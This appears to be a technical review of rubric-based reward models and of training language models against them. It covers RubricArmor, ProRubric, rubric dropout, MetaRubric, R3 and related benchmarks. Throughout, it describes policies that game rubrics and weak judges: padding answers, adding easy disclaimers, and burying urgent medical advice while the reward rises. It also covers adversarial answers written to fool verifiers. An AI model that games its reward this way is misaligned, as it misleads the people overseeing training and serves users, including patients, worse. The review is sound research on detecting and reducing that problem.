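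Training this model on marks from several frontier models also raised the share of criteria it handled correctly from 71.7% to 95.0%. Simply imitating the frontier models' marks achieved 94.3%. On answers written to trick it, the finished system gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time, compared with 21.2% without the program's check and 22.4% when the model could see everything. All three versions were about equally accurate on ordinary answers, so a developer who tested only on those would have missed the difference.

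Policies trained with the full method averaged 0.8 to 1.7 points higher across 15 benchmarks than policies rewarded only for a correct final answer. The gain is modest and can't be attributed to the better verifier alone, because the other policies were trained without a rubric.

Mahmoud and colleagues offer a way to tell when to stop, which needs no outside judge. They put the rubric in the policy's prompt, have it write answers, and measure how probable those answers are with and without the rubric:

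$$\Delta=\text{average of}\;\big[\log \pi(y\mid x)-\log \pi(y\mid x,\text{rubric})\big]$$

The logarithms are averages per token (a word or piece of a word). $\Delta$ is normally negative and moves towards zero as the policy learns to write without the rubric what it would have written with it. With the weak verifier, $\Delta$ stopped improving midway through training, within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training reward kept rising almost to the end, so it didn't show this change. Developers can use $\Delta$ to detect when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but not to detect anything the rubric omits.

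### What the rubric leaves out

A perfect verifier would still reward only what the rubric lists. To look for this second fault, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the untrained model with the medical policy trained under the strong verifier. When the three panel models judged with the rubrics, they preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without the rubrics, they preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4%. They also rated both sets of answers from 1 to 7:

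| Quality | Untrained | Trained | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 |

The average answer had grown from about 2,100 characters to 5,800, which the rubrics help to explain. Mahmoud and colleagues sorted nearly 13,000 criteria by what they require and found that 90.2% of the weight rewards the presence of something, whether a fact, a list, a disclaimer or a style. Only 8.6% depends on the absence of errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of presence criteria that the policy met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The rate for safety disclaimers, which are easy to add to any answer, rose fastest, from 25.6%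 to 60.4%.

The policy never reached the cap here, since it still met fewer than half of the presence criteria at the end of training. Its answers had already become worse by the other standard, so distortion seems to be the more pressing worry in practice.

Any estimate of how much worse the answers became depends on how far one trusts the judges who worked without the rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues call them rubric-free, but they did have written criteria, which named the five qualities in the table and described the score levels. Their instructions also told them to score an answer that listed many items and got several wrong below a shorter, accurate one. The scale for factual correctness is based on the number of errors, with a 5 for one or two and a 1 for five or more, so an answer three times as long with the same proportion of false claims would get a lower rating.

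This matters because, in the same paper, as the policy met more presence criteria for a given prompt, its answers tended to contain more false claims (a correlation of 0.20), but the proportion of claims that were false hardly changed (−0.01). A patient may well be worse off with four false statements than with two, so the lower rating is defensible. Even so, the lower rating suggests that the policy mostly learned to make more claims, and is weaker evidence that it became less accurate.

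On HealthBench prompts the reversal was milder. Excluding ties, the judges with rubrics preferred the trained policy on 68% of prompts, and the judges without them preferred the untrained model on 57%. The overall rating fell by only 0.24. Mahmoud and colleagues link the milder reversal to HealthBench's more balanced rubrics, which give 22.5% of their weight to absence criteria. But that balance can't explain the smaller fall in the ratings, because the policy had trained on other rubrics and the judges giving those ratings did not see HealthBench's. The kind of question probably matters too.

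Adding more penalties lowered the final score in the RubricHub experiments, and Mahmoud and colleagues leave the test of targeted penalties to future work. Another way to repair a rubric is to look for the omissions before training starts. *Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) does this by having language models attack the rubric. An attacker writes an answer meant to satisfy every criterion and still be bad. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms the fault, a repair model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer finds that the other valid criteria are intact. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

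In one example, a rubric for a question about the capital of France checks only that the answer is Paris, so an answer that places Paris in Asia gets full marks. The repaired rubric also checks the location.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues measured the quality of their rubrics by preference accuracy on nine sets of answer pairs. Rubrics that a language model wrote in one step averaged 70.11%, the best earlier method 73.97%, and RubricArmor 77.09%. RubricArmor worked best when its attacker wrote answers with deliberate faults. When the attacker only described possible faults, the average fell to 71.69%, and accuracy on two of the nine sets was lower than with the one-step rubrics. When it wrote answers without deliberate faults, the average was 72.80%.

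Policies trained with these rubrics did best on 13 of 15 measures, though often by small margins. For example, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct had a style-adjusted win rate of 56.60% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, compared with 55.22% for the next best method. The experiments don't track reward hacking during training, so the evidence that it decreases is indirect.

The improvement levels off after a few rounds, and the number of criteria barely grows (from 4.36 to 4.66 per prompt on one benchmark). Yang, Zhang and colleagues take this as a sign that the rubric has converged, but it could also mean that the attacker can't produce new kinds of faults. The method can find only faults that its own models can produce and recognise, and a policy that generates millions of answers during training may find others.

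### Sums that hide a critical failure

Even a rubric that lists the most important requirement can undervalue it. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) traces much of this problem to the weighted sum, in which each criterion adds its points regardless of what else the answer gets right. An answer that fails to tell a patient to go to hospital can make up the lost points with a reminder to drink water, which is much easier to write.

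The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on RubricHub's medical prompts and measured its coverage and appropriateness. Coverage is the score on HealthBench's detailed criteria for each prompt, which resemble the training rubrics. Appropriateness is the score on a separate set of criteria that physicians agreed on, such as stating an emergency referral clearly. Training raised coverage from 26.6 to 32.1 and lowered appropriateness from 54.1 to 26.0. When a user wrote only "My baby has a fever", the trained policy replied with nearly 11,000 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

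The incentive to name checklist items exists before training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and scored them again. Naming an extra item from the checklist without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important recommendation lowered it by 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed it.

Their repair, ProRubric, sorts a prompt's criteria into two to five groups, such as ruling out emergencies and deciding where the patient should go. A group earns its weight only if the answer meets every criterion in it:

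$$R=\frac{\sum_k W_k\prod_{i\in I_k} q_i}{\sum_k W_k}$$

Here $W_k$ is the total weight of group $k$, $I_k$ is its list of criteria, and $q_i$ is 1 if the answer complies with criterion $i$ and 0 if not. One failure makes the product zero. In practice, a judge reads a description of the group and gives a single verdict for the whole group. The description ends with a failure clause, such as delaying urgent care, and an answer that triggers it gets no marks for the group, whatever else it contains.

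Grouping criteria changes how much each improvement adds to the score. Suppose three equal criteria carry 30% of the weight between them. If they are summed, going from never meeting one of them to always meeting it adds 10 points out of 100. If they are grouped, the policy earns the 30 points only when it meets all three. Assuming the criteria are independent, the same improvement then adds an average of 24.3 points if the policy already meets each of the others 90% of the time ($30\times0.9\times0.9$), but only 2.7 if it meets each of them 30% of the time.

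The researchers compared ProRubric with other ways of using the same medical rubrics, averaging three training runs for each:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Weighted sum, with a lower limit on length | 27.1 | 30.4 |
| Same criteria in groups, wording unchanged | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 |
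| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 |

Shortening the answers by 42% made almost no difference to appropriateness, so length alone is not the cause. A stronger penalty for moving away from the original model restored appropriateness, but only because it kept the policy from learning much. Changing how the criteria were combined, without changing their wording, did help.

Implicit scoring, the simplest alternative, which Gunjal and colleagues had tried, did as well as ProRubric in medicine, so a developer with medical rubrics could try it first. In their image work, Yu and colleagues use a stricter rule that gives no reward to an answer that fails any essential criterion, however well it does on the rest.

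None of these rewards restores appropriateness to its original level. ProRubric recovers 10.8 of the 28.1 points lost, and its answers still run to about 9,800 characters, compared with 3,000 for the untrained model. The groups themselves are added together, so more material can still earn more marks. Supervised training on good example answers from the same dataset did far better on appropriateness, scoring 66.3 with similar coverage, though it lowered the model's scores on two tests with answer keys.

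Mahmoud and colleagues attribute the reversal in their own experiment to missing criteria, while *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes it to summing the criterion scores. The figures are consistent with both explanations. A better way of combining the same criteria recovers more than a third of the loss, and much of the rest may come from what the criteria omit, since none of them discourages unnecessary length.

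The damage also varies greatly by subject. The next table shows the change in the study's appropriateness score after training with a weighted sum, along with how often two judges preferred the untrained model when they saw no rubric:

| Subject | Change in appropriateness | DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred untrained | GPT-5.6-luna preferred untrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | −28.9 | 65.7% | 93.6% |
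| Science | −11.2 | 1.2% | 90.3% |
| Dialogue | −7.1 | 24.3% | 44.9% |
| Writing | +16.0 | 0.0% | 1.4% |

In writing, training on a fixed rubric with a weighted sum improved the answers by every measure in the table. The researchers say they don't know why, but suggest that a writing policy may work new material into the text instead of appending it. In science, the two judges disagree almost completely, so the result depends on which judge is used. These results complicate any general claim that fixed rubrics make answers worse.

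### Rubrics that stay the same while the policy changes

If a criterion never changes, a policy has all of training to find a shortcut that satisfies it. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) observed this in *Rubric Dropout*. They trained Qwen3-8B on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and every 20 steps they also had a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, score the policy's answers on HealthBench-Hard. Both judges' scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. In science, the stronger judge's score fell by about 22 points from its peak.

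One fix is to leave out a random 30–50% of a rubric's criteria at each training step. All answers to the same prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, so their scores stay comparable. A policy that has learned to open every answer with a tidy list earns nothing for the list whenever the criterion about organisation is left out.

A short calculation shows what this does to the training signal. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's mark on criterion $k$ and the average mark of all answers to that prompt. The answer's advantage over the others is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If each criterion drops out independently with probability $f$, then

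$$\mathbb{E}[\tilde u]=(1-f)\,u,\qquad \mathrm{Var}[\tilde u]=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

where $\tilde u$ is the advantage on the remaining criteria. On average, dropout only shrinks the advantage, and GRPO's rescaling cancels that. What remains is noise. If an answer leads by 4 points on one criterion, half of the time the lead disappears, and the variance at $f=0.5$ is 4. If it leads by 1 point on each of four criteria, the average lead is the same but the variance is 1. Narrow tricks therefore give a noisier signal than broad improvements. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim that it is the established cause of their results.

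Dropping half of the criteria at each step raised the average score from the stronger judge over steps 400–600 by 2.0 points in medicine and 7.0 points in science. Dropping similar criteria together helped further. If a rubric states a requirement twice, independent dropout at 50% removes both copies only a quarter of the time. Otherwise, at least one copy remains and continues to reward the same trick.

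Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. In science, performance fell 16.4 points from its peak with dropout and 21.5 points without it. In medicine, the policy without dropout peaked at 31.2%, higher than the 30.1% that the policy with dropout averaged later on. A developer who could tell when to stop training would get most of the benefit without changing the reward.

It is also unclear whether the rubric was at fault, because the training judge was GPT-4o-mini, the weak verifier in the experiment by Mahmoud and colleagues. In that experiment, the HealthBench score also peaked and then fell under GPT-4o-mini, but under GPT-OSS-120B, with the same fixed rubrics, it rose for most of the run and then held nearly steady. Some of the apparent staleness of rubrics is probably due to policies learning to exploit errors in a weak judge's scoring.

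Other methods change the rubric during training. In 2025, Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues proposed online rubric elicitation, which draws new criteria from comparisons between pairs of answers. Mahmoud and colleagues cite this work and DR Tulu, which also uses changing rubrics, for the argument that rubrics written in advance miss behaviour that appears only once the policy has changed.

Fan and Yoon take a more conservative approach in MetaRubric. They keep the rubric fixed for a stretch of training and then revise it in two ways. First, they adjust the weight of each group of criteria according to how often the policy fails them:

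$$w=\omega\,e^{\tau},\qquad \tau\leftarrow\tau+\eta\,(L-\bar L)$$

Here $\omega$ is the original weight, $\tau$ the adjustment, $L$ the group's failure rate, $\bar L$ the average failure rate and $\eta$ the step size. Limits on $\tau$ prevent an optional criterion from outweighing an essential one. A language model may also reword an ambiguous criterion, for example by changing a requirement to consider the patient's location into one to ask for it. The new wording is kept only if it preserves the original meaning and makes the judge agree more closely with a reference panel on new answers. MetaRubric therefore clarifies and reweights the rubric's existing criteria, but is not designed to add missing ones.

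On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research with an answer key, MetaRubric scored 6.0 to 20.4 points higher than GRPO with a fixed judge. Much of this gap comes from using GRPO as the baseline, since MetaRubric beat the best of GRPO's newer relatives by only 0.2 to 1.8 points. These results come from one training run per setting.

Another result from the same paper is better evidence that timing matters. Fan and Yoon trained a new Qwen3-4B policy on MetaRubric's final rubric without revising it. The new policy scored 9.04 on HealthBench-Hard, compared with 8.83 for the untrained model and 13.02 for a policy trained while the rubric was being revised. On a test with dental X-rays, the final rubric recovered about a fifth of the gain from training with the changing rubric. If the final wording and weights were simply better, they should have helped more. Fan and Yoon suggest that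 the revisions suited the mistakes the original policy was making at the time.

However, reweighting criteria can make performance worse. Yang, Guo and colleagues tested POW3R, an existing method that gives more weight to criteria on which a prompt's answers differ. In their medical setting, it did worse than leaving the weights unchanged (27.0% versus 28.2%). They suspect it concentrates the reward on the criteria the policy is learning to exploit.

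### Objections to the evidence

The argument from incompleteness also applies to learned preference models, which are fixed proxies too unless someone keeps retraining them. Gao, Schulman and Hilton showed in 2023 that optimising a policy against such a model first raises and later lowers true quality, as measured by a stronger reward model. Yang, Guo and colleagues say they found the same pattern with rubrics. Mahmoud and colleagues did not train a policy against a preference model for comparison, so their experiment can't show whether rubrics are more or less vulnerable to this decline.

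The standard of quality in these experiments is weak. Except on tests with answer keys, language models judged the comparisons between trained and untrained policies, and judges without a rubric have their own biases. Physicians wrote the criteria for appropriateness, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro applied them. Mahmoud and colleagues checked their panel against experts on individual criteria, using other rubrics and answers from older models. They did not ask clinicians which of the two policies they preferred, though the reversal depends on that comparison.

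Mahmoud and colleagues also ran each configuration only once, and they acknowledge that their evidence about presence criteria is correlational. The policy met more of these criteria, wrote longer answers and made more false claims over the same period, but this doesn't show that any of these changes caused another. The ProRubric experiments partly address these limitations for medicine. A similar reversal occurred in a different model over three runs, and changing how the criteria combine, with everything else held constant, changed the outcome. No comparable experiment has varied the share of weight on presence criteria.

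### Which steps of the argument hold

All rubrics are incomplete lists, whether they are static or evolving. A catch-all criterion fills the gaps only by relying on the judge's own knowledge. Training with either kind of rubric improves the qualities it lists, but only those the verifier detects. With a weak verifier, a large and growing part of the apparent gain in medicine and science was false.

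The claim that unlisted qualities get worse is much less general. It has good support in medicine when the reward is a weighted sum of separate scores, mixed support in science, and none in writing. Combining the same criteria differently prevents more than a third of the loss in medicine, so that part of the loss comes from the weighted sum rather than from the use of rubrics.

The last step, that nobody can complete the list in advance, is probably true, but it supports a weaker conclusion than critics of fixed rubrics need. RubricArmor and ProRubric both bring measurable improvements with rubrics that are finished before training and stay fixed. The direct evidence for changing a rubric during training comes mainly from single runs that beat the best alternatives by small margins. A team that trains on medical rubrics with GPT-4o-mini and a weighted sum would do better to replace the model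 and the weighted sum first, and to stop training when an independent score peaks. It could then test whether revising the criteria during training adds anything.

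## Reward models that accept any rubric

A team that revises its criteria during training needs a judge that can apply the new wording immediately. Such judges predate the term "rubric-agnostic". *Prometheus* (2023) describes a model whose prompt contains an instruction, an answer to evaluate, a reference answer worth full marks, and a rubric. The rubric has one criterion and a description of each score from 1 to 5. The model writes feedback and then gives a score.

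In *Prometheus 2*, Kim, Suk and colleagues (2024) criticised open evaluators for often judging only general qualities such as helpfulness. Their model accepts custom criteria and can either score one answer or choose between two. On eight benchmarks, it agreed more closely with people and proprietary judges than any other open evaluator they tested did.

R3, which came a year later, also gives true-or-false verdicts, and its prompt has no reference answer. Anugraha and colleagues list nine earlier systems with customisable rubrics, so accepting any rubric was not new. R3 differs mainly in offering all three kinds of verdict in an open model trained on at most 14,000 examples, compared with about 300,000 for Prometheus 2.

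### What R3 takes in and gives back

R3 reasons at length about the task, input, answers and rubric in its prompt, then returns a short explanation and a verdict in one of three forms.

| Form | Answers supplied | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Pointwise | One | A score from 1 to 5 |
| Pairwise | Two | Response 1 or Response 2 |
| Binary | One | True or false |

In one pointwise example from the training data, a user asks how many primes there are between 1 and 100 and requests a list of them. The answer gives the number as 30 and includes a refusal to list them. The task is to judge whether the conclusion is logically sound, using a rubric that runs from entirely false to entirely correct. The reasoning that R3 learns to imitate gives the correct number as 25, notes that the list is missing, and assigns a score of 1 because the answer fits that level's description.

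### Fourteen thousand examples out of four million

Anugraha and colleagues started with more than 4 million examples from 45 public sources, covering conversation, maths, code and classification tasks, such as deciding whether a summary is faithful to its source. Some datasets contain only right answers, so the researchers took wrong ones from multiple-choice options or had GPT-4.1 mini write them.

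To choose 20,000 varied examples, they set a quota for each dataset, turned each instruction and input into a vector, and grouped similar vectors into clusters. A quarter of the examples from each cluster were the ones nearest its centre. To fill the remaining places, the researchers repeatedly added the example $x$ with the highest value of

$$0.5\,\mathrm{sim}(x,q_C)-0.5\max_{x_r\in R}\mathrm{sim}(x,x_r)$$

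where $q_C$ is the centre of the cluster, $R$ is the set of examples already chosen and $\mathrm{sim}$ measures how similar two vectors are. An example does well if it is typical of its cluster but unlike anything already in the set.

Most of these examples had no rubric. For pointwise tasks, the researchers kept the original rubric if there was one and otherwise had GPT-4.1 mini write one. For pairwise and binary tasks, they used templates, with three phrasings for each form. One pairwise template defines the first verdict as "Response 1 provided better response, rejecting Response 2" and the second as the reverse.

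DeepSeek-R1, a large reasoning model, then judged all 20,000 examples and wrote out its reasoning. GPT-4.1 mini shortened anything over 4,096 tokens. A first filter kept only the 13,772 examples on which DeepSeek-R1's verdict matched the existing label. A second filter removed those that a small model, Qwen3-4B, got right in all five attempts without reasoning, which left 3,949.

The first filter removed about 59% of the pointwise examples but only 20% of the pairwise ones, going by the published label counts. Matching a label exactly is harder on a five-point scale than in a choice between two answers. The pointwise share of the data fell from 28% to 16%, which matters for a rubric-agnostic model because the pointwise examples are the ones whose rubrics contain real criteria.

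Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 93 reasoning traces by hand. On scales from 1 to 3, the traces averaged 2.9 for factual correctness and 2.8 for logical coherence. The authors drew the sample from the smallest set, so every trace had led to the right verdict. Neither scale measures whether the verdict follows from the rubric.

In the last step, the researchers used supervised fine-tuning to train Qwen3 models of three sizes, and several other models, to reproduce DeepSeek-R1's reasoning and verdicts. Some versions use LoRA, which needs fewer computing resources because it freezes the original parameters and trains a small number of added ones.

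### Results against the untrained models

The base models could already judge answers when prompted, so the fair comparison is with the same model before training:

| Base model | RM-Bench | RewardBench | XSUM faithfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 74.0 → 80.6 | 81.8 → 87.5 | 75.9 → 66.7 |
| Qwen3-8B | 72.4 → 81.4 | 82.7 → 88.8 | 72.5 → 65.8 |
| Qwen3-14B | 81.5 → 84.0 | 88.7 → 89.6 | 70.2 → 68.5 |

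On the two preference benchmarks, the smaller models gained a lot and the largest gained little. RM-R1, a 32-billion-parameter model that works out its own criteria, scored 91.4 on RewardBench. R3's best result there was 91.0, from a 14-billion-parameter LoRA version trained on only the 4,000 hardest examples.

The 14B model's gain on RM-Bench came entirely from maths (88.0 to 93.8) and code (70.7 to 79.1). Its accuracy fell from 76.4 to 73.4 on chat and from 91.0 to 89.5 on safety. Two datasets of maths and code pairs make up about 41% of the 14,000 training examples, so the model improved in the areas it was trained on most. The smaller models improved in all four areas.

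The XSUM column shows how often a model agreed with human annotators on whether a news summary was faithful to its article. All the fully fine-tuned R3 models beat DeepSeek-R1 and Prometheus 2 on this test, but three of the LoRA versions scored below both. Anugraha and colleagues are therefore wrong to stress that every R3 model beat the two. All three Qwen3 models scored higher before training. The six models trained on the full 14,000 examples scored between 57.3 and 75.9 before training and between 64.3 and 68.5 after it. DeepSeek-R1 scored 60.4. Perhaps all six learned something of their teacher's standard of faithfulness, which helped the weakest models and harmed the strongest.

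All three Qwen3 models became better at judging the coherence of the same summaries. Training with one method on one dataset therefore made the models better at applying one criterion and worse at another, which an average over benchmarks would hide.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time, using LoRA and the 14B model:

| Training data | RM-Bench |
|---|---|
| Complete | 83.5 |
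| Without the short explanation | 83.1 |
| *Untrained Qwen3-14B* | *81.5* |
| Random instead of diverse examples | 77.0 |
| Without rubrics | 76.3 |
| Without reasoning | 71.2 |

Three of these changes made the trained model worse than the untrained one. The reasoning matters most, and the explanation that users see hardly affects accuracy.

Something other than missing criteria must explain most of the seven-point loss without rubrics, because RM-Bench is a pairwise test and R3's pairwise rubrics contain no criteria. Anugraha and colleagues do not specify whether they also removed the rubric from the test prompts. If they left it in, the model was tested on an unfamiliar format.

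### Training policies with R3

To test whether R3 helps in training, Anugraha and colleagues used several reward models to choose the better answer in each pair of a public preference dataset. They then trained a small policy, Llama 3.2 3B Instruct, on the choices with DPO. GPT-4.1 mini scored the results on WildBench, a set of 1,024 real user requests, and on MT-Bench, a shorter test of conversation.

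| Reward model that labelled the pairs | Parameters | WildBench | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 15.70 | 5.75 |
| R3-Qwen3-4B | 4 billion | 22.00 | 5.95 |
| R3-Qwen3-14B, LoRA | 14 billion | 23.45 | 6.20 |
| RM-R1 | 32 billion | 22.28 | 6.01 |
| Nemotron | 49 billion | 22.83 | 6.38 |
| Nemotron, multilingual | 49 billion | 23.30 | 6.20 |

R3 matched models more than three times its size, though a lead of 0.15 points is too small to mean much. The comparison lacks two obvious baselines: labels from the untrained Qwen3-14B and the human labels included in the dataset. Without them, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from R3's training.

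In an appendix experiment, R3 scored the policy's own answers during training. With the 8B model as judge and GRPO comparing 16 answers per prompt, the policy's WildBench score rose from 12.66 to 22.68. With the 14B LoRA model as judge, it reached only 19.32 with 8 answers per prompt and 18.65 with 16.

The researchers suspect that R3's scores are poorly calibrated, which harms GRPO more than DPO. Their other results suggest a simpler reason for the difference between the two judges. The 14B LoRA model is better than the 8B model at choosing between two answers but worse at scoring a single answer, and GRPO needs a separate score for each answer. On FeedbackBench, a test of pointwise scoring, the correlation with the reference scores was 0.71 for the 8B model and 0.64 for the 14B model.

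They also conclude that DPO generally works better than GRPO here. That conclusion depends on how one interprets a discrepancy in the paper, where the same starting policy scores 15.70 on WildBench in the DPO experiment and 12.66 in the GRPO experiment. With the 8B judge, GRPO finished about one point higher than DPO on WildBench and gained 10.0 points from its starting score, compared with 6.0 for DPO. On MT-Bench, where the starting scores agree, DPO was slightly ahead (6.13 to 6.07). DPO was certainly faster, taking about 4 hours on four H100 processors, compared with 88 for GRPO with 16 answers.

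### Whether the rubrics were really unseen

Anugraha and colleagues write that R3 can evaluate answers against any rubric, including rubrics it did not see in training. They do not report separate results for familiar and unfamiliar rubrics. They explain that each example has its own rubric and prompt, with no overlap between training and test, so the test set has no familiar rubrics to compare with.

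That description is fair for the pointwise data but not for the pairwise and binary examples, which make up about 84% of the 14,000. Their rubrics come from a handful of templates, none of which names a specific quality such as clarity or brevity. The pairwise benchmarks use the same form of prompt, so they test R3 on new questions and answers but with a rubric that appears thousands of times in R3's training data.

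R3 may still have learned to follow criteria that appear outside the rubric. In one pairwise example, the task description asks for the factually more accurate answer, but the rubric mentions only which response is better. Repeating the main criterion in the task description would probably help users who supply a custom rubric.

FeedbackBench is the best evidence for the claim. It has 1,000 rubrics that appear nowhere in the training data, and its scores are Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely and 0 when they are unrelated. R3 training raised Qwen3-14B's score from 0.67 to 0.72. Prometheus 2 reached 0.79, which Anugraha and colleagues attribute to its specialising in this kind of rubric. The same explanation partly applies to R3, because FeedbackBench is the test portion of a dataset that supplied 9% of R3's training examples. R3 had therefore trained on rubrics in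 a similar style, and Qwen3-14B could already apply the FeedbackBench rubrics fairly well before that training.

### Tests with written principles

Two other groups built reward models around short written principles and tested them on principles more directly. In *RewardAnything*, Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) wrote 200 principles about content, structure, tone, logic and style, using 150 for training and keeping 50 for a new benchmark, RABench. For each test prompt, ten language models wrote answers intended to follow the principle, four stronger models ranked the answers, and two people checked each ranking.

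Their model, built on Qwen3-8B, ordered 81.9% of answer pairs correctly, compared with 71.3% for Qwen3-8B before this training and 82.5% for GPT-4.1. The 50 principles were absent from training, so this is better evidence of generalisation than R3's pairwise results, although the same researchers wrote the training and test sets and similar models labelled them.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues trained RewardAnything with GRPO, rewarding the model for rankings close to the reference. When they used supervised fine-tuning on the same data instead, accuracy fell to 62.3%, well below the untrained model, and they concluded that supervised fine-tuning leads to memorising. In R3's experiments, however, supervised fine-tuning did almost as well as reinforcement learning, scoring 83.5 on RM-Bench against 83.8, and reinforcement learning took 14 times as much computing. The results may differ because RewardAnything's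 training data consist of scores and rankings, whereas R3's include DeepSeek-R1's reasoning. When the researchers removed that reasoning, R3 also scored below its base model.

Yu, Zeng and colleagues then trained a policy using a principle that was in neither set: refusals of harmful requests should be gentle and offer an alternative, and harmless requests should not be refused. After training with 2,000 prompts and no preference data, the policy still refused unsafe requests at a high rate, mistakenly refused slightly fewer harmless ones, and more often gave constructive refusals instead of blunt ones. This is closer to what rubric-agnostic models are meant to do than R3's experiments with policies, in which the choice of criteria played no part.

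Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *RLBFF*, a paper from NVIDIA, reduce the rubric to a single principle with a yes-or-no answer. For a prompt $x$, an answer $y$ and a principle $c$, the reward is

$$r=\log P(\text{yes}\mid x,y,c)-\log P(\text{no}\mid x,y,c)$$

The reward is 0 when the model gives both verdicts the same probability and rises as "yes" becomes more likely. One version of the model produces only this verdict and takes less than a tenth of a second, while R3 and other reasoning judges take more than ten seconds.

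The principles come from comments that annotators wrote about answers. DeepSeek V3 turned the comments into principles such as "clarity" or "accuracy of information", citing the words that supported each one. The researchers kept a principle only if the other annotators raised a similar point about the same answer. This filter reduced 1.2 million principles to about 33,000 examples with 1,414 distinct principles, more than half of which are a single word.

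To test their models, they built PrincipleBench, a set of 487 pairs of answers. For each pair, three annotators agreed that one answer met a principle and the other did not. Their fast model scored 91.6%. R3 scored 67.2%, the lowest of the nine models tested.

R3's poor result may not simply reflect a failure to follow principles. Judges that compare two answers got credit only if they chose correctly in both orders, while models that score each answer separately are unaffected by order. On another benchmark with the same rule, RewardAnything chose correctly 77.1% of the time when the better answer came first and 65.1% when it came second. R3 may also favour the first answer. The version tested here was trained on the set of about 4,000 examples, in which Response 1 was the correct verdict 36.5% of the time and Response 2 30.4%.

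The other reason is that an ordinary Bradley–Terry model, which receives no principle, scored 89.5% on PrincipleBench. The clearer or more accurate of two answers is usually better overall too, so a model can do very well on this test without using the principle.

### The same answers under opposed rubrics

A more demanding test compares the same two answers under opposed rubrics, such as one for brevity and one for detail. The answer that is better overall is then the wrong choice under one of the rubrics. R3's published experiments do not include such a test.

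*Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models* (Pitis, Xiao and colleagues, 2024) introduced a dataset of more than 10,000 pairs of answers written by GPT-4 Turbo, each with two criteria that favour different answers. In one example, a user wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. One answer discusses vitamins and the Canadian origin of Hawaiian pizza, and the other discusses sales and supply chains. The first should win under a criterion about nutrition and history, and the second under a criterion about economic impact.

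Without a criterion, every model's accuracy was close to 50%. With one, Prometheus 2 reached 79.9%, GPT-4 Turbo 90.1% and people 97.0%. A 7-billion-parameter model that the researchers trained partly on such pairs reached 98.5%.

These figures measure accuracy under one criterion at a time, so they overstate how often a verdict flips as it should. If $p_A$ and $p_B$ are a model's accuracies under the two criteria, the share $F$ of pairs that it gets right under both satisfies

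$$p_A+p_B-1\;\le\;F\;\le\;\min(p_A,p_B)$$

With an average accuracy of 79.9%, Prometheus 2 gets both verdicts right for somewhere between 60% and 80% of pairs.

Two ordinary scalar reward models scored 86.7% and 87.6%, higher than Prometheus 2, when their prompts included the criterion. They weren't trained to apply rubrics, but they can treat a criterion as part of the user's request, so a scalar model is rubric-free only when its prompt contains no rubric.

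Comparing similar models with and without a criterion shows how much each benchmark depends on it:

| Benchmark | Without the criterion | With the criterion |
|---|---|---|
| PrincipleBench | 89.5 | 91.6 |
| RABench | 67.4 | 81.9 |
| Opposed criteria (Pitis and colleagues) | 51.1 | 98.5 |

The first row compares two models with similar training data, the second compares RewardAnything with a version trained and used without principles, and the third compares one model with itself. The last row is the only one where a model needs the criterion to succeed.

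The pizza example also shows a weakness of the test. GPT-4 Turbo wrote each answer to suit one criterion, so the answer about economics is full of economic terms, and a reward model may be able to pick the right answer just by matching words. Pitis and colleagues acknowledge that they made the cases rather easy to keep the labels reliable.

They also ran a harder test, in which they took existing answer pairs and told the models to give poor answers higher ratings. A model that followed the instruction would nearly always choose the answer labelled worse. On a set of pairs written by GPT-4, Prometheus 2 still chose the answer labelled better 71.1% of the time, compared with 30.9% for GPT-4 Turbo and 29.3% for the specially trained model. These models are all from 2024, and newer ones may do better.

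More recent experiments have found related faults in judges. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept the rubric fixed and changed the answer. Mistral-7B wrote one answer to satisfy the rubric and another to violate it, and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct judged both. Its verdict changed as it should in only 37.7% of pairs. Some of the failures may have occurred because Mistral-7B, a small model, may not always have written what it was asked to, though the researchers checked the answers.

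*Rubric Semantics or Numerical Priors?* (2026) tests for the opposite fault, a verdict that changes when it should stay the same. The researchers reversed the numbers on a rubric's levels but kept the descriptions, so the best answers should get the lowest number. They then converted the scores back and compared them with the originals, allowing for the normal variation between two runs of the same judge. Across 35 combinations of judge and benchmark, no judge was fully immune to the change. R3's pointwise prompt asks for a score from 1 to 5. If 5 was nearly always the best level in training, R3 could have learned to associate that number with quality instead of using the description.

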